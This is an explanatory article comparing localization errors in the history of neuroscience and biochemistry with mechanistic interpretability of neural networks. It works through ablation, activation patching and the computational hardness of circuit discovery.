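# Whether complete access to a neural network's internals removes the causes of historical localization errors

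## Localization claims, their failures, and the parts of a neural network

Localization means attributing a function to a particular part of a system. Examples include the claims that a patch of the left frontal lobe produces speech and that one enzyme turns sugar into alcohol. Scientists have made such claims about living things for more than two centuries, and have had to withdraw or rework many of them.

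More recently, researchers have begun to make the same kind of claim about artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image classifiers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which parts of a network produce which of its behaviours, and how. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, urge the field to borrow its strategies from the life sciences, including localization. They argue that because training, rather than a programmer, determines what each part of a network does, it is better to study a complex network as one would an organism.

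If the strategies carry over, the old mistakes might too. One reason to hope they won't is that anyone with a network's files has complete access to it, meaning they can read every internal number, set any of them to any value, and rerun the network on any input. No biologist has had such access to a brain or a cell. How much this access helps prevent the mistakes depends on what caused them.

### Decomposition and localization

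The vocabulary for this subject comes largely from *Discovering Complexity* (1993, second edition 2010), by the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* counts the book as the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a school whose members think that explaining things in biology mainly means finding mechanisms.

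Decomposition, in their usage, treats one activity of a whole system as the product of a few simpler internal functions that interact very little. Investigators can also decompose the system itself into physical parts. Localization joins the two by identifying each function with the behaviour of a specific part. For example, one might decompose the ability to repeat a word one has just heard into recognising the sounds, holding them in mind for a moment and moving the mouth, and then look for the stretch of brain that does each job. The part need not be a single lump of tissue, since a functional unit can be scattered through the system. But anyone who makes a localization claim is committed to the view that something in the system really does that job.

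Bechtel and Richardson call both procedures heuristics, meaning shortcuts that greatly reduce search but fail in predictable circumstances. For example, a geneticist predicting the make-up of a population from ten genes, each with two variants, needs only ten frequencies if the genes are inherited independently. If the genes are linked, the geneticist has to track combinations of variants, which takes 1,023 frequencies. People cannot think about many interacting variables at once, so they start by assuming that there are few. This motive comes more from the investigator's limits than from the instruments, so a scientist with perfect data would share it.

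Whether a system really divides into parts is a separate question. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the term "nearly decomposable" for a system whose parts depend mainly on their own internal causes and affect one another only weakly or slowly. In *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Bechtel repeats Simon's example of a building with well-insulated rooms at different temperatures. Each room quickly reaches an even temperature, almost regardless of its neighbours, while the building as a whole takes much longer. Over the short run, one can therefore study a room alone, but only while the internal walls are in place.

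Scientists seldom know in advance which kind of system they are studying, and they often start with *direct localization*, which attributes the whole phenomenon to a single component. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) gives the example of Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. Evidence that this kind of explanation falls short then frequently leads to *complex localization*, in which several components each perform part of the task and pass their results to the next. In 1874, Carl Wernicke proposed an explanation of this kind for language, distinguishing several language tasks and assigning them to different areas.

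Researchers often then find feedback between the components. The last stage of the sequence is an *integrated mechanism*, in which what a component does depends partly on how the others act on it, so nobody can fully specify its function by studying it alone. Bechtel's example is a 1991 map of the macaque visual system, which shows 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all those possible. Most of the connections run in both directions. The regions still do different jobs (some process colour, others shape or movement), so functions can still be localized, but each claim is harder to state.

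In the milder kind of localization error, which Bechtel and Richardson call false localization, the system has distinct components, but investigators pick out the wrong ones or describe the system at the wrong level. The more serious error is looking for separate parts in a system that barely decomposes, which hides the interactions that matter most.

Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, argues that a failed localization may teach investigators more than a successful one. An investigator who succeeds with a direct localization learns where an effect comes from but not how it comes about, whereas a failure reveals that the simple picture left out something about the system's organisation. A long record of revised claims therefore does not prove that the method was bad. What needs explaining is why investigators treated some claims as settled when those claims assigned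 a part the wrong function, or too large a share of a function.

### Four claims and their revisions

Around 1800, Franz Joseph Gall assigned each of 27 mental faculties, including verbal memory and destructiveness, to its own region of the brain. Later neuroscientists kept his idea that regions differ in function but dropped his map of faculties.

Nineteenth-century experimenters turned to removing pieces of the brain. Pierre Flourens concluded in 1824 that the pigeon's cerebrum has no specialized regions, and Hermann Munk in 1881 placed basic visual processing in the occipital lobe. Bechtel recounts that the work of Munk and his contemporaries made Flourens's conclusion untenable, and that recordings from single cells later narrowed Munk's, because cells in his occipital area seemed only to detect edges, while areas further forward responded to motion, colour and shape.

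In 1897 Eduard Buchner attributed fermentation to zymase, his name for a single substance dissolved in the juice of pressed yeast. Biochemists later replaced this explanation with a pathway of successive reactions. The lecture slides *Mechanistic Ideas of Life* follow the change step by step.

In *The oxygen-transferring ferment of respiration*, Otto Warburg (1931) identified an iron-containing catalyst that transfers oxygen in cellular respiration, but conceded that this was "not the whole story". *Amazing structure of respirasome* describes the long series of enzymes and helper molecules that biochemists later found. Warburg's catalyst remains part of this series, and *Warburg effect(s)* identifies it as cytochrome oxidase.

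Munk's lobe does take part in seeing, and Warburg's catalyst in respiration, but scientists revised their estimates of how much each contributes.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Its *weights* are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every input; a large language model has many billions of them. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. The calculation proceeds in *layers*, each of which uses its own weights to combine earlier activations into new ones. A single run from input to output is a *forward pass*.

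Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, often thousands long. This list is the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the stream is a running total. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the last position into a score for every token that might come next.

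Two kinds of component add to the stream, usually one after the other within each layer. An *attention head* moves information between positions. For the current token, it computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, mixes information from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "Mary lost the book, so she", a head might carry information about Mary to the position of "she". An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) neuron* works within one position. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's stream and applies a simple function, typically one that turns negative values into zero or something close to it. The result is the neuron's activation. The network multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by this activation and adds the product to the stream.

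The "part" in a localization claim could be a neuron, a weight, an attention head or a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that neurons, weights and attention heads often fail to match any meaningful function, and that researchers have turned to more distributed units. One such unit is a direction in activation space, which is a particular combination of many activations.

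The residual stream also leaves Simon's question open. Components communicate by adding to a shared total, so each one's contribution is easy to write down. But every later component takes the whole total as its input, so almost any component can affect almost any component after it.

### Ablation and activation patching

Much of the evidence for localization in networks comes from intervening on a component and observing the effect on the output. A toy network is enough to show the two main procedures. Imagine one that scores loan applicants from their income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, by means of two neurons:

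neuron 1 = max(0, 2 × income − debt)

neuron 2 = max(0, income + debt)

score = 2 × neuron 1 + neuron 2

The "max" turns any negative result into zero. Applicant A has an income of 3 and a debt of 1, which gives activations of 5 and 4 and a score of 14. Applicant B has an income of 2 and a debt of 3, which gives activations of 1 and 5 and a score of 7.

In *ablation*, the experimenter removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation and letting the rest of the forward pass run as usual. The experimenter has to choose the new activation, called the *replacement value*. Replacing neuron 1's activation with zero lowers A's score from 14 to 4. Replacing it with 3, the neuron's average activation over the two applicants, lowers the score only to 10.

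*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input. If the experimenter copies neuron 1's activation from B's run into A's, A's score becomes 6.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaltered | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| B, unaltered | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| A, neuron 1 set to zero | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A, neuron 1 set to its average | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| A, neuron 1 patched from B | 1 | 4 | 6 |
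| A, neuron 2 patched from B | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The arithmetic of the two procedures is the same, and the difference lies in what the experimenter wants to know. Patching suits the question of why two inputs lead to different outputs. B scores 7 points less than A. Swapping in B's value for neuron 1 costs A 8 points, swapping in B's value for neuron 2 gains A 1 point, and together these make up the 7. (They add up exactly because the score is a plain weighted sum of the two neurons. With more layers in between, they need not.)

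For applicants like these, each extra unit of debt lowers the score by 1, but raises it by 1 if neuron 1 is held at a fixed value. In a sense, then, the penalty for debt is located in neuron 1. However, 4 of the 5 points that each unit of income adds to the score also come through neuron 1, so "the debt neuron" would be a bad name for it. An investigator who knew all six weights could still choose that name after running only the experiments on debt.

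### The argument from complete access

The hope that network research will avoid the troubles of biology rests on an argument with two premises.

1. Experimental limits caused the localization errors of the past. An experimental limit is something the investigators could not record, reach or control.
2. Complete access removes those limits for trained networks.
3. So localization claims about trained networks should escape those errors.

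If the first premise is only partly true, and experimental limits account for only some of the errors, the conclusion holds only for those. The rest would come from conceptual mistakes in the question, the categories or the rule of inference, which perfect data would not correct. The label "debt neuron" would be a mistake of that kind. The second premise is also less secure than it looks, because a researcher who can write any replacement value into a network still has to decide which one to write. Even if both premises hold, researchers may make errors with networks that biologists never had occasion to make.

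The following sections test the first premise one cause at a time, from crude lesions to badly chosen categories, to determine whether complete access removes each one.

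## What complete access includes, and how to sort the causes of an error

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, gave six reasons why his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. Each reason corresponds to a limit on brain research.

| What network researchers have | The limit in brain research |
|---|---|
| The response of every neuron to any number of inputs, without noise | Instruments reach only some neurons, for a limited set of stimuli, and synapses tire |
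| Every connection and its weight | Wiring maps are hard to obtain, and lack the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits |
| Many neurons that share the same weights | There are too many different neurons to study each one |
| Inputs built from scratch to excite a chosen neuron | Features that occur together in natural stimuli are hard to tell apart |
| Exact ablations, and edits to single weights | Silencing or driving chosen neurons takes special techniques |
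| The same network in every laboratory | Every brain differs, and experimenters soon lose access to the neurons they have studied |

Most of these advantages come with access to a network's files, but shared weights come from the network's design. Image classifiers often apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so one neuron has thousands of copies. Olah estimates that the early visual layers of InceptionV1, one such classifier, contain about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex.

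The inputs built from scratch also help with interpretation. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect a whole head, or only an ear or an eye, and photographs can't easily show which, because dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' heads. In *feature visualization*, researchers start from random noise and adjust the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. If the result is just an eye, the neuron probably responds mainly to eyes, though the result also depends on what constraints the researchers place on the image. But Olah points out that nobody knows the range of functions a neuron might perform, so researchers can't simply list a few hypotheses and design an experiment to choose between them.

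The last row of the table holds only for networks whose developers publish the weights. InceptionV1 is one of these. Olah and colleagues at other institutions all call neuron 447 in one of its layers a car detector, and anyone who doubts the label can examine the same neuron.

### The worm with a complete wiring map

Biology has come closest to complete access with the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) presented the first map of an animal's whole nervous system. The team traced each neuron by hand through stacks of electron micrographs, as Emmons (2015) recounts in *The beginning of connectomics*. The work took 15 years and recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical junctions between neurons.

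The map helped explain some behaviours, as its makers had hoped. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston used the anatomy to pick out likely touch receptors, killed them with a laser, and found that the worm no longer responded to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. Other behaviours were harder to trace, partly because the map showed which neurons touch which, but not how strongly each connection acts or whether it excites or inhibits. In his 1987 thesis, *Studies on the Development and Organisation of the Nervous System*, Richard Durbin did not try to predict which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

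In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured what the wiring map had left out by using light to activate neurons one at a time and recording how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then compared the responses with a simulation built from the wiring map, with connection signs estimated from gene expression. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to respond more, but overall its predictions of response size fitted the data worse than assigning every pair the same average response.

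Some of the mismatch came from the missing connection strengths and signs. When Randi and colleagues fitted these to the measured responses, without allowing any new connections, the agreement improved but remained poor. Another part came from molecules that neurons release and that drift to other neurons outside the wiring. Mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release matched the wiring map somewhat better than normal worms did.

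The wiring still matters a great deal. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a later model from the same laboratory, trained on some of the measured responses to predict the rest. It predicted them well when researchers restricted it to the worm's real connections, and poorly when they scrambled the connections or dropped the restriction.

The worm therefore does not prove that complete access is of little use, because nobody has had complete access to a worm. In a trained network, the weights include the strength and sign of every connection, and one component can affect another only through operations written in the code, so there is no counterpart to the drifting molecules. The worm's responses also varied between trials and between animals, whereas a network run twice on the same input gives the same result, apart from rounding or any randomness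 that its users build in.

### What access leaves out

Even with complete access, a researcher has to choose what to explain. In the loan network from the previous section, "Why did A score higher than B?" and "How does the network treat debt?" call for different experiments. With a language model, the researcher has to choose a behaviour, a set of inputs on which the model displays it, and a number that measures it. Researchers also differ on what counts as a good answer. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, note that AI researchers mostly want to know how a component contributes to the output, while neuroscientists want components that they can match to brain areas or known brain phenomena. A network could satisfy the first group but not the second, even if both had complete access to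 it.

Complete access also doesn't supply the right units of analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which contains all the instructions but none of the variable names a programmer would use to understand them. Researchers also need a rule for inferring a part's function from an observed effect. For example, they can know that ablating a part lowers a score by 10 points without knowing what that part does.

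Training history is often missing as well. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2019), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, include it in "full experimental access", arguing that researchers know every stimulus a network has seen and the learning process that set its weights. That is true of the people who trained the network, but someone who downloads the finished weights may get neither. OpenAI, for example, released the weights of its language model GPT-2 but not the text used to train it. Missing history makes it harder to explain why a part of the network exists. A researcher may establish that an attention head copies names but be unable to say whether training favoured the head for that or for something else it also does.

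### Any part, but not every combination

A researcher who can ablate any component still can't test every combination of components, because there are too many. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads. Testing them one at a time takes 144 runs per input, and testing every pair takes 10,296. Each head can be ablated or left alone, so there are 2^144 possible subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. A computer that tested a billion subsets a second would need roughly 7 × 10^26 years. This estimate covers only one input and one choice of replacement value, and it leaves out the model's 36,864 MLP neurons.

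So researchers test components singly or in small groups and infer the rest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example in which this inference goes wrong. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and has six components:

- component 1 outputs x₂
- components 2 and 3 both output x₁
- components 4 and 5 both output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match
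- component 6 always outputs 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. Components 2 and 3 always agree, so they cancel, and so do components 4 and 5. The output therefore always equals x₂.

Suppose a researcher has narrowed the search to components 1, 2 and 3, which together still give the right output. Component 1 also gives the right output alone, because components 2 and 3 only cancel each other. But removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, so all three look essential until the researcher removes 2 and 3 together.

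Similarly, researchers can run a network on any input without knowing what it does on every input. They usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues tested circuits in small image classifiers with verification software, which can prove statements about a continuous range of inputs. They found that circuits that had passed the usual sample tests could stop agreeing with the full network after tiny changes to an image. Their algorithms return circuits that provably agree with the network throughout the chosen range.

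### The cost of finding a circuit

A huge number of candidates does not by itself make a search hard. Navigation software quickly finds the shortest route across a road network, even though the number of possible routes is astronomical. Similarly, an algorithm might be able to find the right circuit without trying every subset.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied *multilayer perceptrons*, which are networks made only of layers of simple neurons. They asked whether a given network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input. They proved that no fast algorithm can answer this question in general, assuming that P ≠ NP, which is unproven but which most computer scientists believe. An algorithm is "fast" here if its number of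 steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

One proof by Adolfi and colleagues uses a puzzle known to be hard for computers, which is to decide, from a list of people and their friendships, whether some group of *k* people are all friends with one another. They showed how to turn any such puzzle into a network with one neuron per person, one per friendship, and two more. The network contains a circuit of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2 neurons that can do the network's job on its own if and only if the group of friends exists. For three friends, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle fast. They also ruled out some fast approximations, including any that guarantees a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

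A year later, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham extended their analysis to many other queries in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Their results included the following.

| Query | Is there a fast algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Find at most *u* neurons that reproduce the output alone, on one input | No |
| The same, on every possible input | No, and the problem is probably harder still |
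| Find at most *u* neurons whose ablation changes the output | No |
| Find at most *k* neurons that, when patched from another input, carry over its output | No |
| Check that ablating up to *k* neurons from a chosen group never changes the output | No, but feasible if the group is small |
| Find a circuit of any size that reproduces the output on one input, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Yes |
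| Find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Yes |

Every "No" again depends on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The circuit, ablation and patching queries remain hard even for networks with few layers.

The next-to-last row helps explain what practical methods achieve. A popular algorithm by Conmy and colleagues removes one component at a time, as long as the behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such an algorithm is well suited to finding a circuit with at least one indispensable neuron, but that the circuit may also contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Newer methods are faster. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces one that requires computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it considers in the model. That speed is compatible with the theorems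 as long as the method does not always find the smallest circuit.

The theorems concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Some of the hard queries can also be translated into a standard logic problem that existing software often solves quickly. The proofs are about multilayer perceptrons, but transformers contain these as components, so the results bear on any search of a transformer that goes down to its neurons.

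In the 2024 paper, Adolfi and colleagues conclude that being able to observe and perturb everything does not directly make it possible to answer questions efficiently, and that its value "might be overstated". The first point is well supported for claims that a circuit is the smallest possible, or that no small group of neurons matters. It has less bearing on the errors in the previous section. Warburg's mistake was not a failure to find the smallest set of enzymes, and seeing that "debt neuron" is a bad label does not require searching 2^144 subsets. But searching does take so much computation that shortcuts are unavoidable, which again raises the question of when they mislead.

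### A test for sorting causes

The following test, which is this reference's own, separates errors due to experimental limits from conceptual ones.

1. State the claim that later researchers withdrew or revised, and the evidence for it.
2. Keep the investigators' question, their categories and the rule by which they got from evidence to conclusion.
3. Grant them perfect records and exact interventions on the same system.
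4. Ask whether they would still have made the error.

If the error disappears, an experimental limit caused it, and complete access should prevent the equivalent error in a network. If the error remains, its cause was conceptual.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) is a precedent for the third step. It assumes that the practical obstacles to understanding neural circuits are gone and proves that the computational difficulty remains. The paper is about how hard the task is, whereas the test here is for finding why a particular claim was wrong.

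The loan network gives applicant A a score of 14. Suppose an investigator tries to silence neuron 2 with an imprecise probe that also silences neuron 1. The score falls to 0, and the investigator concludes that neuron 2 produces the whole score. An exact ablation would have lowered the score only to 10, and by the same reasoning the investigator would have credited neuron 2 with 4 of the 14 points. The probe caused the error, since replacing it with an exact ablation removes the error.

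A second investigator studies only the effect of debt and calls neuron 1 the debt neuron. The measurements were exact, but the investigator wrongly assumed that a part through which debt has its effect must be a part *for* debt. Better instruments would not correct that assumption. The three-part circuit of Hadad and colleagues also illustrates a conceptual error. Someone who assumes that a part is needed whenever removing it alone does damage will misjudge components 2 and 3, however exact the ablations are.

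When an error has more than one cause, as many do, one can remove the limits one at a time and see how much of the error goes with each. Randi and colleagues came close to doing this with the worm. Neither the fitted strengths and signs nor the mutation removed more than part of the mismatch between wiring and activity. The rest could come from other unmeasured facts, from their simplified simulation, or from the expectation that one can read the flow of signals off a wiring diagram at all. When the evidence can't separate the causes, the verdict is "mixed", with the share of each unknown.

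A serious objection to the second step is that investigators with perfect records would not have kept their old question, because better data also change what people ask. In the worm, for example, researchers had no good way to tell which neuron was which in whole-brain recordings until 2021. A colour-coded map of cell types then let them compare the recordings with the wiring neuron by neuron, and they found no correlation. The Transmitter reports that researchers now want to know why stimulating the same cell sets off different neurons in genetically identical worms, and whether states such as hunger are responsible. Nobody could have asked that in any detail with the 1986 map alone.

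The objection is right about how science develops, so we should use the test to separate two ways data can help, not to predict what would have happened. Exact ablation keeps the first loan investigator from forming the false belief. The second investigator forms it anyway, and more data can help only by giving someone a reason to drop it. If an old error would have disappeared only because perfect records led to a better question, it counts as a conceptual error that access would have helped to correct.

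### Preventing an error and correcting it sooner

Optimists still have a stronger argument than the one in the previous section. They can grant that complete access does not prevent conceptual errors, but argue that it makes them short-lived. A wrong idea about the brain can last for decades because the experiment that would refute it is slow or expensive, or requires an instrument that no one has invented yet. In the worm, 35 years passed between the publication of the wiring map and its first comparison with recordings from identified neurons across the brain. With a small network, the equivalent comparison might take an afternoon. If one run of GPT-2 takes a hundredth of a second, ablating every pair of attention heads on one input takes less than two minutes. A critic can also repeat the original experiment on the same neurons, so neither side can blame the disagreement on a different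 animal or a poor recording.

The complexity results lend this reply some support, because for several of the hard queries, checking an answer is quick even though finding one is slow. Suppose a researcher claims that 20 neurons is the fewest that can reproduce a network's output on some input. Proving the claim may be infeasible, but a critic who guesses a working circuit of 15 neurons can refute it with a single run. A single input on which a circuit fails is also enough to refute the claim that the circuit works on all inputs.

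But somebody has to look for the counterexample. The second loan investigator could run a million more experiments on debt, and every one would fit the label "debt neuron". Varying income would expose the mistake in seconds, but the existing results give no reason to try it. The speed of correction therefore depends both on how easy experiments are to run and on whether other people have different hypotheses and a reason to test them. When experiments are easy to run, researchers can also produce new claims faster than anyone checks them.

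The delay in correcting a false localization matters more if people act on the claim in the meantime. If the claim is published in a journal and refuted three months later, before anyone has acted on it, complete access has done nearly as much good as preventing the error would have. But if an engineer has already deleted the supposed debt neuron to make lending fairer, the network has also lost most of its response to income, and applicants have received the wrong scores for those three months.

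## Crude lesions and exact ablations

A surgeon who removes a piece of brain to find out what it does may destroy more or less tissue than intended, or may destroy the right tissue but also cut nerve fibres that only pass through the region on their way elsewhere. In both cases, the lesion differs from the one the surgeon thinks they made. If complete access to a neural network prevents any of the historical localization errors, it should prevent these.

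### Goltz and Ferrier in London

In August 1881, the physiologists Friedrich Goltz and David Ferrier debated before an audience of 3,000 at the International Medical Congress in London. Ferrier maintained that functions are located in small, separate centres of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and Goltz denied it. Tyler and Malessa (2000), in *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory*, recount that Goltz described dogs that had supposedly lost the cortex of both hemispheres and yet showed no muscle weakness or loss of basic sensation. Ferrier answered that this was incompatible with his own experiments on monkeys, in which small lesions produced clear deficits every time.

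Both men had brought animals. One of Ferrier's monkeys had lost the use of one side of its body, and when the French neurologist Charcot saw it he exclaimed, "C'est un malade!" ("It's a patient!"). A committee later examined the brains. Ferrier's lesion was confined to a limited area, as he had said, but Goltz's lesions were much less widespread than expected. His dogs still had some of the cortex that they needed to have lost for his argument to hold.

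Leftover tissue was especially damaging to Goltz's argument. He thought that the loss of an ability after an operation proves little, since the operation may have side effects elsewhere in the brain. But if an animal keeps an ability, he argued, the destroyed area cannot be the only one that supports it. That inference is sound as long as the whole area is gone, so a lesion that is too small misleads people who argue from what an animal can still do. Oversized lesions cause errors in arguments from lost abilities.

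Gamboa argues in *Goltz against cerebral localization* that Goltz's surgery was crude on purpose, although historians have often treated him as careless. From 1875 to 1878, Goltz drilled holes in dogs' skulls and washed out brain tissue with a jet of water. He did no autopsies, so nobody can now determine what he removed. He wanted the damage to vary, reasoning that if the brain consisted of separate centres, the water would hit different centres in different dogs and their symptoms should differ. Instead, he reported similar symptoms in case after case. According to *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, an 1882 digest of his London talk, extensive damage to both hemispheres permanently dulled a dog's senses without abolishing any of them.

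In 1879 Goltz switched to knives and scissors, cut out whole lobes or quarters of the cerebrum, and began doing autopsies. He removed both occipital lobes, where Munk had located vision, from one dog. According to Gamboa, the dog still walked around obstacles but resisted moving when blindfolded, and it avoided sheets of white paper on the floor that healthy dogs walked over. Goltz concluded that it could see but could not recognise what it saw.

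Even an examination after death could produce errors. Five anatomical reports on the London brains appeared in 1883. Langley complained in *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain* that a woodcut in the preliminary account showed a thick mass of connective tissue in Goltz's dog as uninjured cortex. The printers had hurriedly inserted the woodcuts without showing them to the committee.

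With the exact surgery and perfect records that the previous section's test grants him, Goltz could not have said that the London dog had lost its whole cortex, so that error came from an experimental limit. But the dispute would probably have continued. Ferrier also warned against generalising from dogs to other kinds of animal, according to *A robust role for motor cortex*. And Goltz later removed the entire cerebrum from several dogs, kept one of them alive for 18 months, and reported evidence of all the functions that his opponents had placed there. Better surgery would not have shown either side what surviving abilities imply about how an intact brain works, so the verdict on Goltz is "mixed".

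### Fibres that pass through the orbitofrontal cortex

The orbitofrontal cortex lies on the underside of the frontal lobe, above the eye sockets. For decades, many neuroscientists credited it with *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back a response that is no longer appropriate. Much of the evidence came from *reversal learning*. A monkey learns which of two objects has food under it, and once it chooses reliably, the experimenter moves the food to the other object. Monkeys that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex made many more errors after the switch than normal monkeys. They were also less afraid of snakes, which suggested that the region regulates emotion too.

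In those experiments, surgeons had removed the region by suction, which takes out the neurons whose cell bodies lie there but can also take out long fibres passing through from neurons elsewhere. In 2013, Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues separated the two kinds of damage by injecting a toxin that kills neurons by overexciting them but spares the passing fibres (*Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*).

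Seven macaques received the toxin at about 92 sites in each hemisphere, and 12 others had no operation. Scans indicated that the toxin had destroyed an average of 77% of the region (range 64% to 96%). The team compared these monkeys with three that had suction lesions and their 10 controls, all from the same laboratory's earlier experiments. The toxin and suction lesions matched in size and location.

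In the reversal task, each monkey had to get at least 28 of 30 choices right on one day and 24 of 30 on the next before the food moved, and the food moved nine times. The toxin group learned each reversal as quickly as the controls, while the suction group made far more errors. To test emotion, the experimenters put food at the back of a clear box and an object inside the box, and measured how long a monkey took to reach over it. Monkeys with toxin lesions hesitated over a toy snake or spider for just as long as their controls. (The procedure had changed since the suction experiments, so the team could not compare the two lesion groups directly on this test.)

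A third task makes it unlikely that the toxin had simply done too little damage. Monkeys learned about 60 objects, half with one food underneath and half with another. The experimenters then let each monkey eat its fill of one food, such as peanuts, and offered it choices between the objects. A normal monkey shifts towards objects that go with the other food. The toxin and suction groups both shifted much less than the controls did, to about the same degree.

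Rudebeck and colleagues then tested their explanation in three of their monkeys, two that had been controls and one that already had a toxin lesion. They used suction and cautery to remove a strip 3 mm wide from the back edge of the orbitofrontal cortex. Removing this strip impaired reversal learning about as much as removing the whole region had.

| Lesion | Monkeys | Reversal learning | Fear of toy snakes | Updating the value of rewards |
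|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction, whole region | 3 | Impaired | Reduced | Impaired |
| Toxin, whole region | 7 | Normal | Normal | Impaired |
| Suction, narrow strip at the back | 3 | Impaired | Reduced | Not tested |

The surviving claim, in the last column, is that the orbitofrontal cortex helps a monkey update what a reward is currently worth and choose accordingly. Murray et al., in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, divided this function by temporarily silencing parts of the region in five monkeys. Silencing the rear part, area 13, disrupted later choices only if it was done while the monkey ate its fill, whereas silencing the front part, area 11, did so only during the choices themselves. A 2024 silencing study, *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, supports the revised account, since monkeys still managed simple reversals but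 did badly when they had to keep track of changing amounts of reward.

Identifying the fibres responsible for the old results has been harder. One candidate is a set of fibres that deliver the chemical messenger acetylcholine to other parts of the frontal lobe. In 2024, members of the same laboratory removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction from one hemisphere in each of three macaques and stained the brains for an enzyme that marks such fibres. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, had less of the enzyme on the operated side than on the intact side. The difference was clear towards the front of that region but not statistically significant further back. Suction therefore seems to cut these fibres, but the experimenters did not test behaviour, so they could not determine whether this loss impairs reversal learning.

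The cortex at the back edge might also matter in its own right. Sallet, Noonan and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function*, scanned nine macaques before and after they learned reversal tasks. Grey matter changed in several frontal areas, most prominently in the rear orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring insula, close to where the narrow strip had been. Suction lesions in two other macaques affected the same set of areas. So removing the strip may have done harm by cutting fibres, by destroying useful cortex, or both. Toxin lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex do impair reversal learning in rats and marmosets, which further complicates the interpretation.

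Even with these doubts, the macaque experiments come close to carrying out the test described in the previous section. The laboratory kept its question, tasks and rule of inference, and changed only how cleanly it made the lesion. With the cleaner lesion, the old conclusion about reversal learning no longer held, which makes this one of the clearest cases of an error caused by an experimental limit. Rudebeck and colleagues note that researchers had also attributed depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and psychopathy to a faulty orbitofrontal cortex, partly because of the deficits seen after the older lesions.

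### What exact targeting removes

An ablation in a network leaves no tissue behind, and anyone can check that it was complete by printing the activations. Goltz also distrusted experiments that stimulated the brain with electricity, because nobody could tell how far the current spread. A change to an activation cannot spread unseen in this way, because it acts only through the network's code.

The transformer's counterpart to passing fibres is the residual stream. Suppose an attention head in layer 3 adds information about Mary to the stream, and a head in layer 8 uses it. If a researcher ablates the MLP neurons in layer 5, only what those neurons add is removed, and the information about Mary stays in the stream. But a researcher who overwrites the whole stream after layer 5 also erases the information about Mary, and could wrongly conclude that layer 5 produces it, repeating the error made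 with suction lesions. Unlike a surgeon with a suction tube, who had no way to spare the fibres, the network researcher can always choose the narrower ablation.

Biologists still struggle with this problem. *Methods matter*, a 2018 primer on lesion techniques, warns that some techniques, including some that produce only temporary lesions, make it hard to avoid affecting nearby white matter.

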